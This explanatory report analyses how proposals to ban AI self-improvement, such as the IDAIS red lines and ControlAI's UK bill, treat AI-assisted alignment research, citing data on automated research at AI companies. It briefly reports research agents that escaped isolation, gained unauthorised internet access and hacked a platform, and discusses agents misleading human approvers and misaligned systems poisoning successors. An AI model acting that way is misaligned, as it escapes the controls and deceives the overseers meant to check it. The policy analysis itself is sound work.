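# How published proposals banning AI self-improvement treat AI-assisted safety research

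## What the proposals restrict, and what AI help with safety research is

Since 2024, scientists, campaign groups and research institutes have published proposals to stop AI systems from improving AI systems. They fear a loop in which each system helps build a more capable one, faster each time, until people lose track of the process and then lose control of it. They most want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. By September 2026, lawmakers had taken up the idea, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United Kingdom and the United States.

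AI companies also use AI systems to research how to make AI safe. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to be honest, so that it admits a mistake instead of covering it up. The researchers give the problem to a group of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours at a time. The agents write questions that tempt a model to bluff, design a change to its training, train a small copy, measure how often the copy still bluffs, and try again. If the law forbids AI systems to design or train AI systems, the laboratory is breaking it, although most of the law's supporters would presumably like models to be honest. The published proposals treat this conflict in different ways, and some contain no provision on safety research.

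In this report, AI improving AI means that an AI system does part of the work of making itself or another AI system more capable, even if that part is as small as fixing one bug in its successor's training code. Recursive self-improvement is a much stronger condition, a loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor with little human work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines it more strictly still, as a system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. A legislator could ban only recursive self-improvement, or could also ban smaller contributions such as the bug fix.

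Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and honesty is one part of it. In AI-assisted safety research, people direct the work of making AI safe and an AI does some of it. In automated alignment research, AI systems choose and carry out most of the steps themselves.

It is unclear whether the honesty experiment counts as AI improving AI. A model could become more honest without becoming more capable, but a model that reports its own errors is also more useful, and a training method that rewards true reports may well reward correct answers in general. Anthropic faced a similar question in April 2026, when it had Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how well the stronger model performed after training under the weaker one. A rule against raising capability could plausibly cover that experiment,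 even though the agents were raising performance toward a known limit and had no way to exceed it.

### Three degrees of AI help

Projects vary widely in how much an AI does and how closely people follow its work. Drafters can place the line between lawful and unlawful help at any of three degrees of AI involvement.

At the lowest degree, the AI is a checked tool. A researcher asks it for a defined piece of work, such as five hundred questions that tempt a model to bluff, and reads the result before using it. A supervised agent carries out a chain of work, but a person specifies or approves each stage before it begins, from the hypothesis to the change in training to the run. Self-directed agents set the research agenda. They decide that bluffing is worth studying, design the experiments and choose what to follow up, while people supply the computers and read the findings.

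Real projects do not always fit these categories. In Anthropic's April experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Nobody approved each stage of the work, so the agents were not supervised in the sense above, but they did not choose their own agenda either. The project was automated alignment research under the earlier definition, because the agents chose most of the steps. A drafter who requires "human direction" without defining it leaves unclear whether one instruction at the start is enough.

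The boundary of the "checked tool" category is also unclear. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows. If an AI checks what an AI wrote and a person signs off at the end, the AI still formally counts as a checked tool, but the person may be checking very little. Any rule that relies on human checking therefore becomes more burdensome to follow as the AI gets faster, which gives laboratories more reason to let the checking become a formality.

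### How much AI research AI systems did by late 2026

Anthropic's internal figures suggest how much existing work a ban could affect. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

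Claude's lead over human researchers is clearest on tasks where someone else has set the goal. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The exact figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training, but the results can be compared fairly between models and with the human researcher.

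People keep more of an advantage in deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

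OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the people's. The ratio measures running time, so it is a poor guide to how much the agents contributed. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

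OpenAI's data on human intervention is relevant to bans that depend on human approval. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and nobody had stepped in during the rest. Although stepping in is different from approving, and a researcher may have planned every stage beforehand, it seems likely that agents were already completing a fair number of half-day tasks with no human decision between the first instruction and the result.

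OpenAI released newer figures in November. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

These all measure activity, which can increase without progress getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses progress itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data over 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed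 about 80% of that acceleration to AI help. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI help accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, or roughly 40% of current progress. This calculation assumes that human and AI contributions simply add up, which they probably do not.

The estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR had seen no such bottleneck. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section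 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so better measurements may be slow to come.

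Neither company's post separates safety research from other work, so AI's share of safety research is unknown. Both kinds of work use the same AI systems, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking only at the tools. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and it gives the hope of solving alignment as one of its reasons for building one.

### Exempt, forbid, permit on a condition, or stay silent

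Drafters can exempt safety research from a ban that would otherwise cover it, which would allow the honesty experiment to go ahead. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, however. A company that wants to continue capability research has a strong incentive to call it safety research, and that claim is hard to disprove because the two kinds of research use overlapping methods.

A proposal could instead expressly forbid it by stating that a safety purpose makes no difference. That would close the loophole but also rule out the experiment, unless people do the agents' share of the work.

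An option between these is to allow the work on a condition. For example, the laboratory may run its agents if a person approves each stage, or if the training stays below a set amount of computation. Such conditions mean the inspector doesn't have to judge motives, but they depend on features of a project that may have little to do with safety. A rule requiring human approval allows a supervised agent to make a model more capable, yet it stops self-directed agents from making a model more honest.

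The last possibility is that a proposal doesn't mention safety research at all. Whether the research is allowed then depends on how broad the proposal's general rule is. If the ban covers AI systems that carry out AI research, it covers the honesty experiment, because designing and testing a training change is AI research whatever the motive. If the ban covers only the building of superintelligence, the same experiment on a small model is lawful, and so is most capability research.

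A narrow law would probably also shift research to whatever it leaves unrestricted, and the work that moves would not necessarily be safety work. OpenAI saw a similar pattern on a small scale after it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026. In the following week, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by 59.2%, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to whatever the restriction left out.

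### The drafters and their texts

If a declaration doesn't mention AI-assisted safety research, whoever later turns the declaration into law will have to decide how to treat it. If a criminal statute doesn't mention it, researchers have to guess how a court will interpret the statute's general wording.

The scientists' main text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. Its signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The statement lists red lines, which are behaviours or uses of AI that must never occur. Neither it nor the later *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has legal force.

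ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the security risks of advanced AI, published the policy plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024 and later drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the UK parliament on September 8, 2026. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back it.

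The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents MIRI's draft treaty from November 2025. The treaty is meant to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available.

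In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, had made a longer case that March in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Neither text has legal force.

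## Human approval as the test: the scientists' red-line statements

In its Beijing statement of March 2024, IDAIS ruled out any AI system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Neither this rule nor the other four red lines, which concern power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception, mention safety research. A laboratory therefore needs people to approve the work and help with it, whether it wants agents to make its next model more honest or better at coding.

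This leaves room for a lot of AI-assisted research, including research that makes AI more capable. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), sounds stricter. It describes the signatories as wanting to prohibit systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". It omits the approval condition, so someone who read only the announcement could easily mistake the statement for a ban on AI improving AI.

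### Which work the line covers

The signatories wrote that no system "should be able to" do these things. This limits what a system can do, whereas most laws limit what a person or company does. A laboratory could therefore cross the line by running a model that could improve itself without approval, even if no model ever did. How strict the limit is depends on what "able" means. If it means having the skill, a model that can carry out the honesty experiment from start to finish is probably over the line already, since designing and running a training change takes much the same skill whatever the change is for. Hardly any automated alignment research could then go ahead. If it means able in practice, the same model is acceptable as long as it cannot start a training run without human approval.

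The practical reading fits the sentence better, because human approval does not change a model's skill. But that reading relies heavily on the controls around the model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer running alignment agents behind similar controls would have trouble showing that the agents could not start an unapproved training run. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

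The line is also narrower than a ban on AI building AI. Apart from exact copies, it covers a new system only if that system is at least roughly as capable as its maker. In the honesty experiment, the agents test their ideas on a smaller, weaker version of the model, so that step needs no human approval. Approval is required once agents use the winning method to train the next full-sized model. A good deal of alignment research would fall outside the line because it uses small models, which are cheap to train.

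The red line also doesn't cover capability research on small models. An agent could search for better training methods on weak systems without human approval, and a person could then apply what it found to a strong one. How much this matters depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest training runs.

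The word "similar" makes the line stricter for full-sized models. If one model trains another to be more honest but no more capable, the trained model still has abilities similar to its trainer's, so the laboratory cannot avoid the condition by proving that the training added no capability.

The red line on copying raises a smaller problem. Laboratories now run research agents in teams, and under a literal reading, an agent that starts ten more instances of its own model to run experiments in parallel has copied itself ten times. The signatories were presumably worried about models spreading beyond their developers' reach. The World Economic Forum (2025), which mentions the Beijing statement as an earlier version of the idea, uses the phrase "unauthorized self-replication". Approving a whole project at once would solve the problem, if an approval can be that broad.

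### What a person approves, and who that person is

"Explicit" means that a company cannot treat a lack of objections as approval. The signatories did not specify how much work one approval can cover.

"Explicit human approval" could mean approval of a whole project, of each stage, or of each change. Suppose a research lead tells a group of agents to find out why the model bluffs and to fix it, and they work on this for three weeks. If she only has to approve the project, her instruction counts as approval, and the agents can do nearly all the research themselves. If she must approve each stage, as the UK bill would require, she has to see the hypothesis before the agents design an experiment, and the design before they run it. If she must approve each change, she has to read every edit to the training code, and the agents become little more than tools whose work she checks.

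The choice matters more now than it did in 2024. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Requiring human approval for each project would probably leave that work as it is, but requiring it for each change would mean people had to resume reviewing work they had only recently handed over.

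The signatories did not say who had to give approval either. It could be a researcher on the project, a safety officer elsewhere in the company or a government inspector. They wanted national regulators to adopt common requirements and developers to prove compliance, so they may have expected companies to approve their own work and answer to a regulator for it. They also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability, so a regulator would at least know about the largest alignment projects.

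The next meeting in the series, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduces early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Above these thresholds, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before any further training or deployment. A safety case is a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe.

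That answers the question of who approves, at least for the strongest models, but the experts would be judging whether the model is safe to train further, not whether AI agents may design that training. A laboratory with an approved safety case still would not know whether its agents needed separate approval for each experiment.

Approval also depends on what the approver knows, and in automated research much of that information comes from the agents. They could describe a change that mainly raises capability as a fix for bluffing, and the research lead could approve it. The Beijing red line on deception is somewhat relevant because it bars systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross the other red lines. An occasional misleading report would not breach it.

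### What "assistance" adds

A person can approve a project and never look at it again. The Beijing signatories apparently wanted more than this when they added "assistance", but they did not define the word.

If "assistance" means doing a real share of the research, automated alignment research would probably fail the test even when everyone has approved it, because the agents do most of the steps and people may do almost none. If any help counts, the requirement is always met, since somebody always supplies the computers and pays for the electricity. The clause concerns what a system can do without people, so it could also mean that the system must depend on a person for some step it cannot carry out alone, such as releasing the computing power for a training run. That person would not need to understand the research. This seems the most natural reading of the whole sentence, and it would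 allow automated alignment research as long as the agents really could not carry out that step themselves.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has no such requirement. One of its examples of possible red lines is a prohibition on systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign attributes this line to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it is weaker than the one the scientists signed in Beijing. It drops the requirement for human assistance, so agents could do everything once a person had authorised it. The word "significantly" also allows small improvements. The sentence about creating new systems is missing too, so it is unclear whether an agent that trains a different model is improving itself. Agents working on honesty could probably argue that they were not.

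However, the example comes from the campaign's FAQ, which carries a warning that its answers may not capture every signatory's views. The call itself, which more than 300 prominent people signed, contains no list of red lines. It urges governments to agree on some by the end of 2026, and the campaign leaves it to scientists and diplomats to define them in talks.

### The other statements

The series began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The statement from that meeting, in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), recommends red lines without naming any. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive their developers. Its organisers summarise the result in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

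| Text | Limit on self-improvement | Safety research its signatories want | AI's part in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Oxford 2023 | None; any system that crosses a future red line must be shut down | One third of leading developers' AI research spending, and at least the same proportion from governments | No mention |
| IDAIS, Beijing 2024 | Human approval and assistance | At least one third of the AI research budgets of developers and government funders | Automated model evaluation, with human oversight |
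| IDAIS, Venice 2024 | Developers must show that systems will not cross lines such as Beijing's | Global funds that grow to a significant fraction of world AI research spending | Automated monitoring and safety checks on running models |
| IDAIS, Shanghai 2025 | Verifiable red lines; the summary names none on self-improvement | Systems designed to be safe from the start | No mention in the summary |
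| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | None in the call; human authorisation in an example | None | No mention |

The Beijing statement comes closest to discussing AI doing safety research when it recommends investing in "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight". Evaluation doesn't create a new system, so it doesn't cross the red line, and oversight is a looser standard than the approval and assistance the red line requires. The automated checks in the Venice statement also apply to an existing model, which they monitor and shut down if it operates outside the conditions its developers planned for. The signatories evidently accepted automated testing of AI systems. Inventing a new way to train an honest model is different work, and they may have left it out simply because AI systems were not yet much good at it.

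In early 2024, the third of research budgets that the signatories wanted spent on safety would have gone largely to human researchers and computing for their experiments. OpenAI's agents now do about three days of work for every day a human works, so a developer that met the target today would very likely spend a good part of the money on agents. The signatories also asked for human help whenever an AI builds another as capable as itself. If that help means doing a substantial share of the research, this demand now conflicts with the one for much more safety research.

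Later meetings have not resolved this. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* summarizes the Shanghai statement as a call for red lines and safe-by-design research. At the World AI Conference, which the Shanghai meeting ran alongside, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned that self-improvement could lead to a loss of control. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration from the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, focuses instead on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with loss of control among the challenges still ahead.

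Newer statements from related groups use tests other than approval. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on September 24 by the organisers of the Global Call and another group, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It calls for a common threshold that independent bodies can verify, because companies currently set and judge their own limits. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, signed both this statement and the Beijing one. FLI took a similar position four days later in Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), which calls for limits until the necessary safety research is done.

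Neither text specifies whether AI systems may do that research. Barring them from it would probably make the limits last much longer, but allowing it would require laboratories to run automated research on AI to find out when such research is safe.

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) is more lenient, opposing only "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" that people cannot monitor and, if needed, halt. It requires no advance approval, so self-directed agents could work on alignment for months while someone watched and could stop them.

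### What individual signatories think

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the clearest evidence of what some signatories think about AI doing safety research. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, who all signed the Beijing statement, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who signed the Global Call. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper does not commit the other signatories of either text.

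The scientists think AI could speed up safety research, and note that it has already found better solutions than human experts to one safety problem, in Anthropic's April experiment with Claude agents. But they consider the reliable use of AI to oversee AI an unsolved problem, and say recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system that helps build its successor could "poison" it. They also expect people to lose the expertise needed to notice such problems as they do less AI research, which would make them worse at judging what to approve.

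They neither propose a ban nor exempt safety research. They want governments to develop ways to pace automated AI research, and suggest using tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power to steer effort towards alignment. They don't discuss whether the pacing should apply to automated alignment research, and some of their options would affect it more than others. A limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period would leave most of it unaffected, while a requirement to monitor automated research closely would apply equally to alignment projects.

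The paper has no general rule that a person must approve and assist whenever an AI improves itself. This does not show that Hinton, Bengio and Song have given up the Beijing red line, since they wrote with nineteen other people, some of them from AI companies, and a joint paper contains what everyone can accept. Still, when they returned to the subject in detail, they focused on the speed of the process and whether outsiders can see it.

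Song is also a vice president of AI research at Meta. According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, she separately told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI is now needed to monitor the work of AI agents because human capacity is too limited. If she is right, a person who approves an agent's work will often be relying on another AI's assessment of it.

### Whether a rubber stamp would be enough

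An obvious objection to the Beijing red line is that a company could satisfy it by having an employee click "approve" a hundred times a day. The clause doesn't require the employee to read or understand the requests. A project to make AI more honest would pass as easily as one to build a far more capable successor, so the red line would add paperwork without changing what research the company does.

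Defenders of the red line can reply that it is a two-sentence statement of principle and that regulators should set the procedure. The signatories asked for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on national rules that pass an international audit. A regulator could require approvers to be qualified and independent of the project, and could limit how many requests each one handles. At least some of the drafters clearly had a demanding check in mind. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reported that, after the Oxford meeting, Stuart Russell said developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

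Another reply is that the clause, as worded, concerns what a system is able to do, so a signature alone doesn't show compliance. The company has to show that the agents could not have gone ahead if the employee had refused. That would rule out approval forms that no technical control enforces, but employees could still approve requests without reading them.

The appeal to regulators was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI systems are already doing a substantial part of AI research, and the detailed rules the signatories wanted in place first do not seem close. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of the workshops that followed the Global Call, cautions that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". In late September 2026, three months before the Global Call's deadline, its organisers were still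 urging governments to open negotiations.

A regulator drafting a rule would also have to decide what approval is for, and the Beijing text gives little guidance on this. If the purpose is to make someone accountable for the result, one signature per project is enough, and automated alignment research can continue at close to full speed. If the purpose is for people to understand each step by which AI becomes stronger, they need to approve each stage, and the AI agents doing the research will spend much of their time waiting for human review.

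## AI doing AI research as the offence: ControlAI's plan and bill

ControlAI took a harder line than the Beijing signatories. Its policy plan *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, sets four safety conditions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. One is "No AIs improving AIs", with no mention of human approval. The others are that AI systems must not be able to break out of the environment they run in, developers must know a system's limits before they deploy it, and no system may reach superhuman ability at general tasks.

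On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in the episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the ban on AI improving AI is so important to the plan because AI systems that can improve themselves or one another could soon get past any limit a government sets. They would work at machine speed, and people who barely understand today's models would be unable to follow what was happening.

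### Found systems and the "major role" test

ControlAI limited this condition to what it calls "found systems", because a loose definition of AI would make it cover a great deal of harmless software. A found system is one produced by mathematical optimisation rather than designed in detail by people. The developers of a language model, for example, write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. Found systems may not improve other found systems, but people may still improve AI, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code. Ordinary training presumably stays lawful too, since people wrote the program that adjusts the numbers.

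The plan also allows small contributions from AI. According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), an essay about this one condition, AI may not have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". AI may write trivial functions, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot may correct typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

Miotti's clearest example of what he wants to stop is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development would be allowed, and the plan doesn't cover AI that designs chips. When the podcast's host asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code from a language model to improve the company's systems, Miotti gave no firm answer. He called it a spectrum and said the danger grows as people delegate more to a machine they don't understand. He added that courts could settle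 the edge cases.

The honesty experiment would probably break this rule, because the agents and the model they change are all found systems, and the agents do most of the research. A laboratory could argue that a more honest model is not "improved" in the relevant sense, but Miotti's reasons for the rule still apply, because people would have trouble following what the agents had done to the model.

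The *Critique* argues that major and minor help cannot be separated. Its author would count a hyperparameter search, a short program that tries many training settings and keeps the best, as a trivial function, even though its purpose is to improve a model. Programmers also often let an assistant draft a function they could have written more slowly themselves, and it's unclear how much time the assistant must save before its help becomes major. The author expects the rule to be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful, especially because laboratories would have strong incentives to push against it.

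ControlAI replied to this criticism that limiting the rule to found systems makes it much less burdensome, because most software is not a found system. But nearly every useful AI system today is one, including ChatGPT. The reply also doesn't address the difference between major and minor help, since a coding assistant that fixes a typo and an agent that redesigns a training run are both found systems. However, the exact boundary matters less at the leading laboratories than it did in 2024. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, which is hard to call minor help.

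### Section 6 of the bill

ControlAI wrote its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft, which existed by May 2026, does not use the terms "found systems" or "major role". It defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. How much the AI contributes still matters, since the research must be automated "to a substantial extent", but the main test is now whether a person controls the direction of the work.

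Section 6 of ControlAI's draft creates a category called "ASI precursor accelerants", meaning technological or scientific objectives that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must make regulations that name automated AI research and development as one of them, but the draft sets no deadline. The Home Secretary may add further accelerants but has no express power to exclude safety research.

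The section then lists the kinds of work that count as AI research and development, many of which are routine in alignment research. The list includes choosing hypotheses and evaluation methods, training and testing AI systems, and designing or modifying "feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms". One standard way to make a model behave better is to have people rate its answers and reward it for the kinds they prefer, which is a feedback and reward mechanism. In the honesty experiment, the questions likely to make the model bluff are an evaluation method, and the change to its training would very likely count too.

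The bill also covers AI systems that act with material autonomy in designing specialised AI hardware, although Miotti had said that the 2024 plan didn't cover chip design.

### Material autonomy

Under the bill, any of this work counts as automated AI research only if the AI acts with "material autonomy". This requires that the AI decides or materially influences the aims, agenda, designs or methods of the research, without a natural person having specified or approved them before each material stage of direction or design.

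The influence condition is easy to meet. An agent has probably influenced the research materially if it suggests why a model bluffs and the team takes up its suggestion. So in practice, most cases will depend on approval. The agents have material autonomy if the research lead gives them one instruction and comes back three weeks later, but not if she approves each stage in advance.

The draft settles several questions that the Beijing statement left open. A human, not another AI, must approve each material stage in advance, but no human has to assist with the work. However, the draft doesn't define a "material stage". Running the same experiment fifty times probably involves no new stage of direction or design, but replacing a failed hypothesis with a new one probably does. If so, agents would have to stop and wait for approval at points where a human researcher would just try something else.

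The word "specified" suggests that a laboratory might avoid some of the waiting by having a person write a detailed protocol on the first day, including what the agents should try if the first fix fails. An open-ended instruction to find the cause and fix it would not be enough, because it leaves the methods to the agents.

The draft is also unclear about how careful the approver has to be. Under section 5, a court deciding whether an AI has dangerous skills such as hacking and manipulation "independently" must disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Section 6 has no such wording. A defence lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to exclude token involvement and chose not to do it here. A prosecutor could answer that someone who clicks a button without reading has not approved anything. The prosecutor's reading fits the purpose of the bill better, but the drafters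 could easily have repeated the phrase.

A smaller drafting problem is that the definition of material autonomy, in subsection (3), refers to research covered by "subsection (3)". This is evidently a mistake for subsection (2), and a court would probably read it that way.

The bill is more lenient than *A Narrow Path* towards supervised capability research. GPT-4 could write most of the code for GPT-5 without breaching section 6, as long as people approved each material stage. The developer would still have to avoid the bill's other offences, which cover building superintelligence and deliberately improving the dangerous skills in section 5. Miotti's example of what the 2024 plan was meant to prevent would therefore not clearly violate the bill.

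### Good intentions and life sentences

Two offences apply to automated AI research. Section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities that fit the description of an accelerant. Section 7 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, and lists accelerants among them. An alignment team whose work counts as an accelerant could therefore be charged with facilitating the development of superintelligence, even if the team opposes it.

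Section 7(3) rules out the defences such a team would naturally raise against a charge of intentional facilitation under section 7(1)(a). It is no defence that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that the team followed a voluntary code for limiting the risks of superintelligence, or that the work was an "adjunct to research for other purposes". The last phrase seems to cover a laboratory whose real subject is honesty and which automates AI research only to study it.

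These exclusions don't apply to section 14, but that section has no defence of good purpose either. The prosecution only has to show that the defendant intentionally engaged in the activity, and English criminal law doesn't normally excuse a crime because the motive was good.

Someone can also commit the section 7 offence by recklessly disregarding the risk of developing superintelligence. The court must then consider what precautions the person took beyond those the government prescribed, but it does not count precautions "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent," the development of superintelligence. Much alignment research is this kind of precaution, since it aims to make a very capable system safe to have around. A company on trial for recklessness could cite in its defence filters that kept dangerous capabilities out of its model, but probably not a method for keeping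 a superintelligent model honest.

The laboratory's best argument may come from the definition of an accelerant. An accelerant must be an objective that the regulations describe and that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The laboratory could argue that agents studying only honesty would not have that effect. The prosecution would answer that the same agents could also design other training changes, so enabling them to work alone brings superintelligence closer whatever they study first. The prosecution also has the simpler case, because the bill treats automated AI research as a single objective regardless of subject.

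An individual convicted under section 7 faces up to life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines if the offence continues. Section 18 applies the same penalties to breaches of section 14. The maximum sentence for letting agents run their own alignment project is therefore the same as for building a superintelligence. A judge could still sentence the two somewhat differently, since the court must consider the offender's role and any steps to limit the risk.

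### Building an AI researcher or using one

It is unclear whether section 6 covers using AI researchers or only trying to create them. The section defines automated AI research as the objective of "enabling" AI systems to do research with material autonomy. If the honesty team rented its agents from another company, then on a narrow reading only the company that developed them for this purpose would be "enabling" them, and the team would not break the law by using them.

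The literal wording supports the narrow reading. A "technological or scientific objective" that somebody might achieve sounds like the goal of a development programme, not like renting an agent for three weeks. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and would have good reason to do so when the penalty is life imprisonment.

On a broad reading, the team enables the agents when it gives them computers, access to the training code and permission to continue on their own. Section 14 sets penalties for activities, which suggests the drafters had more than goals in mind. A later section, on the government's annual report, refers to activity that may "constitute, enable or contribute to" an accelerant. If an activity can constitute an accelerant, the term can hardly mean only a goal. The narrow reading would also let a company obtain a finished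 AI researcher from abroad and use it to develop the company's next model, unless prosecutors could prove intent or recklessness about superintelligence itself.

The broad reading seems more likely to prevail because it fits the bill's purpose. The choice of reading makes little difference to companies like OpenAI, which has publicly made it a goal to build an automated AI researcher and would be at risk under both readings. It matters much more to universities and small non-profits that use other people's agents to study alignment.

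### The rest of the draft

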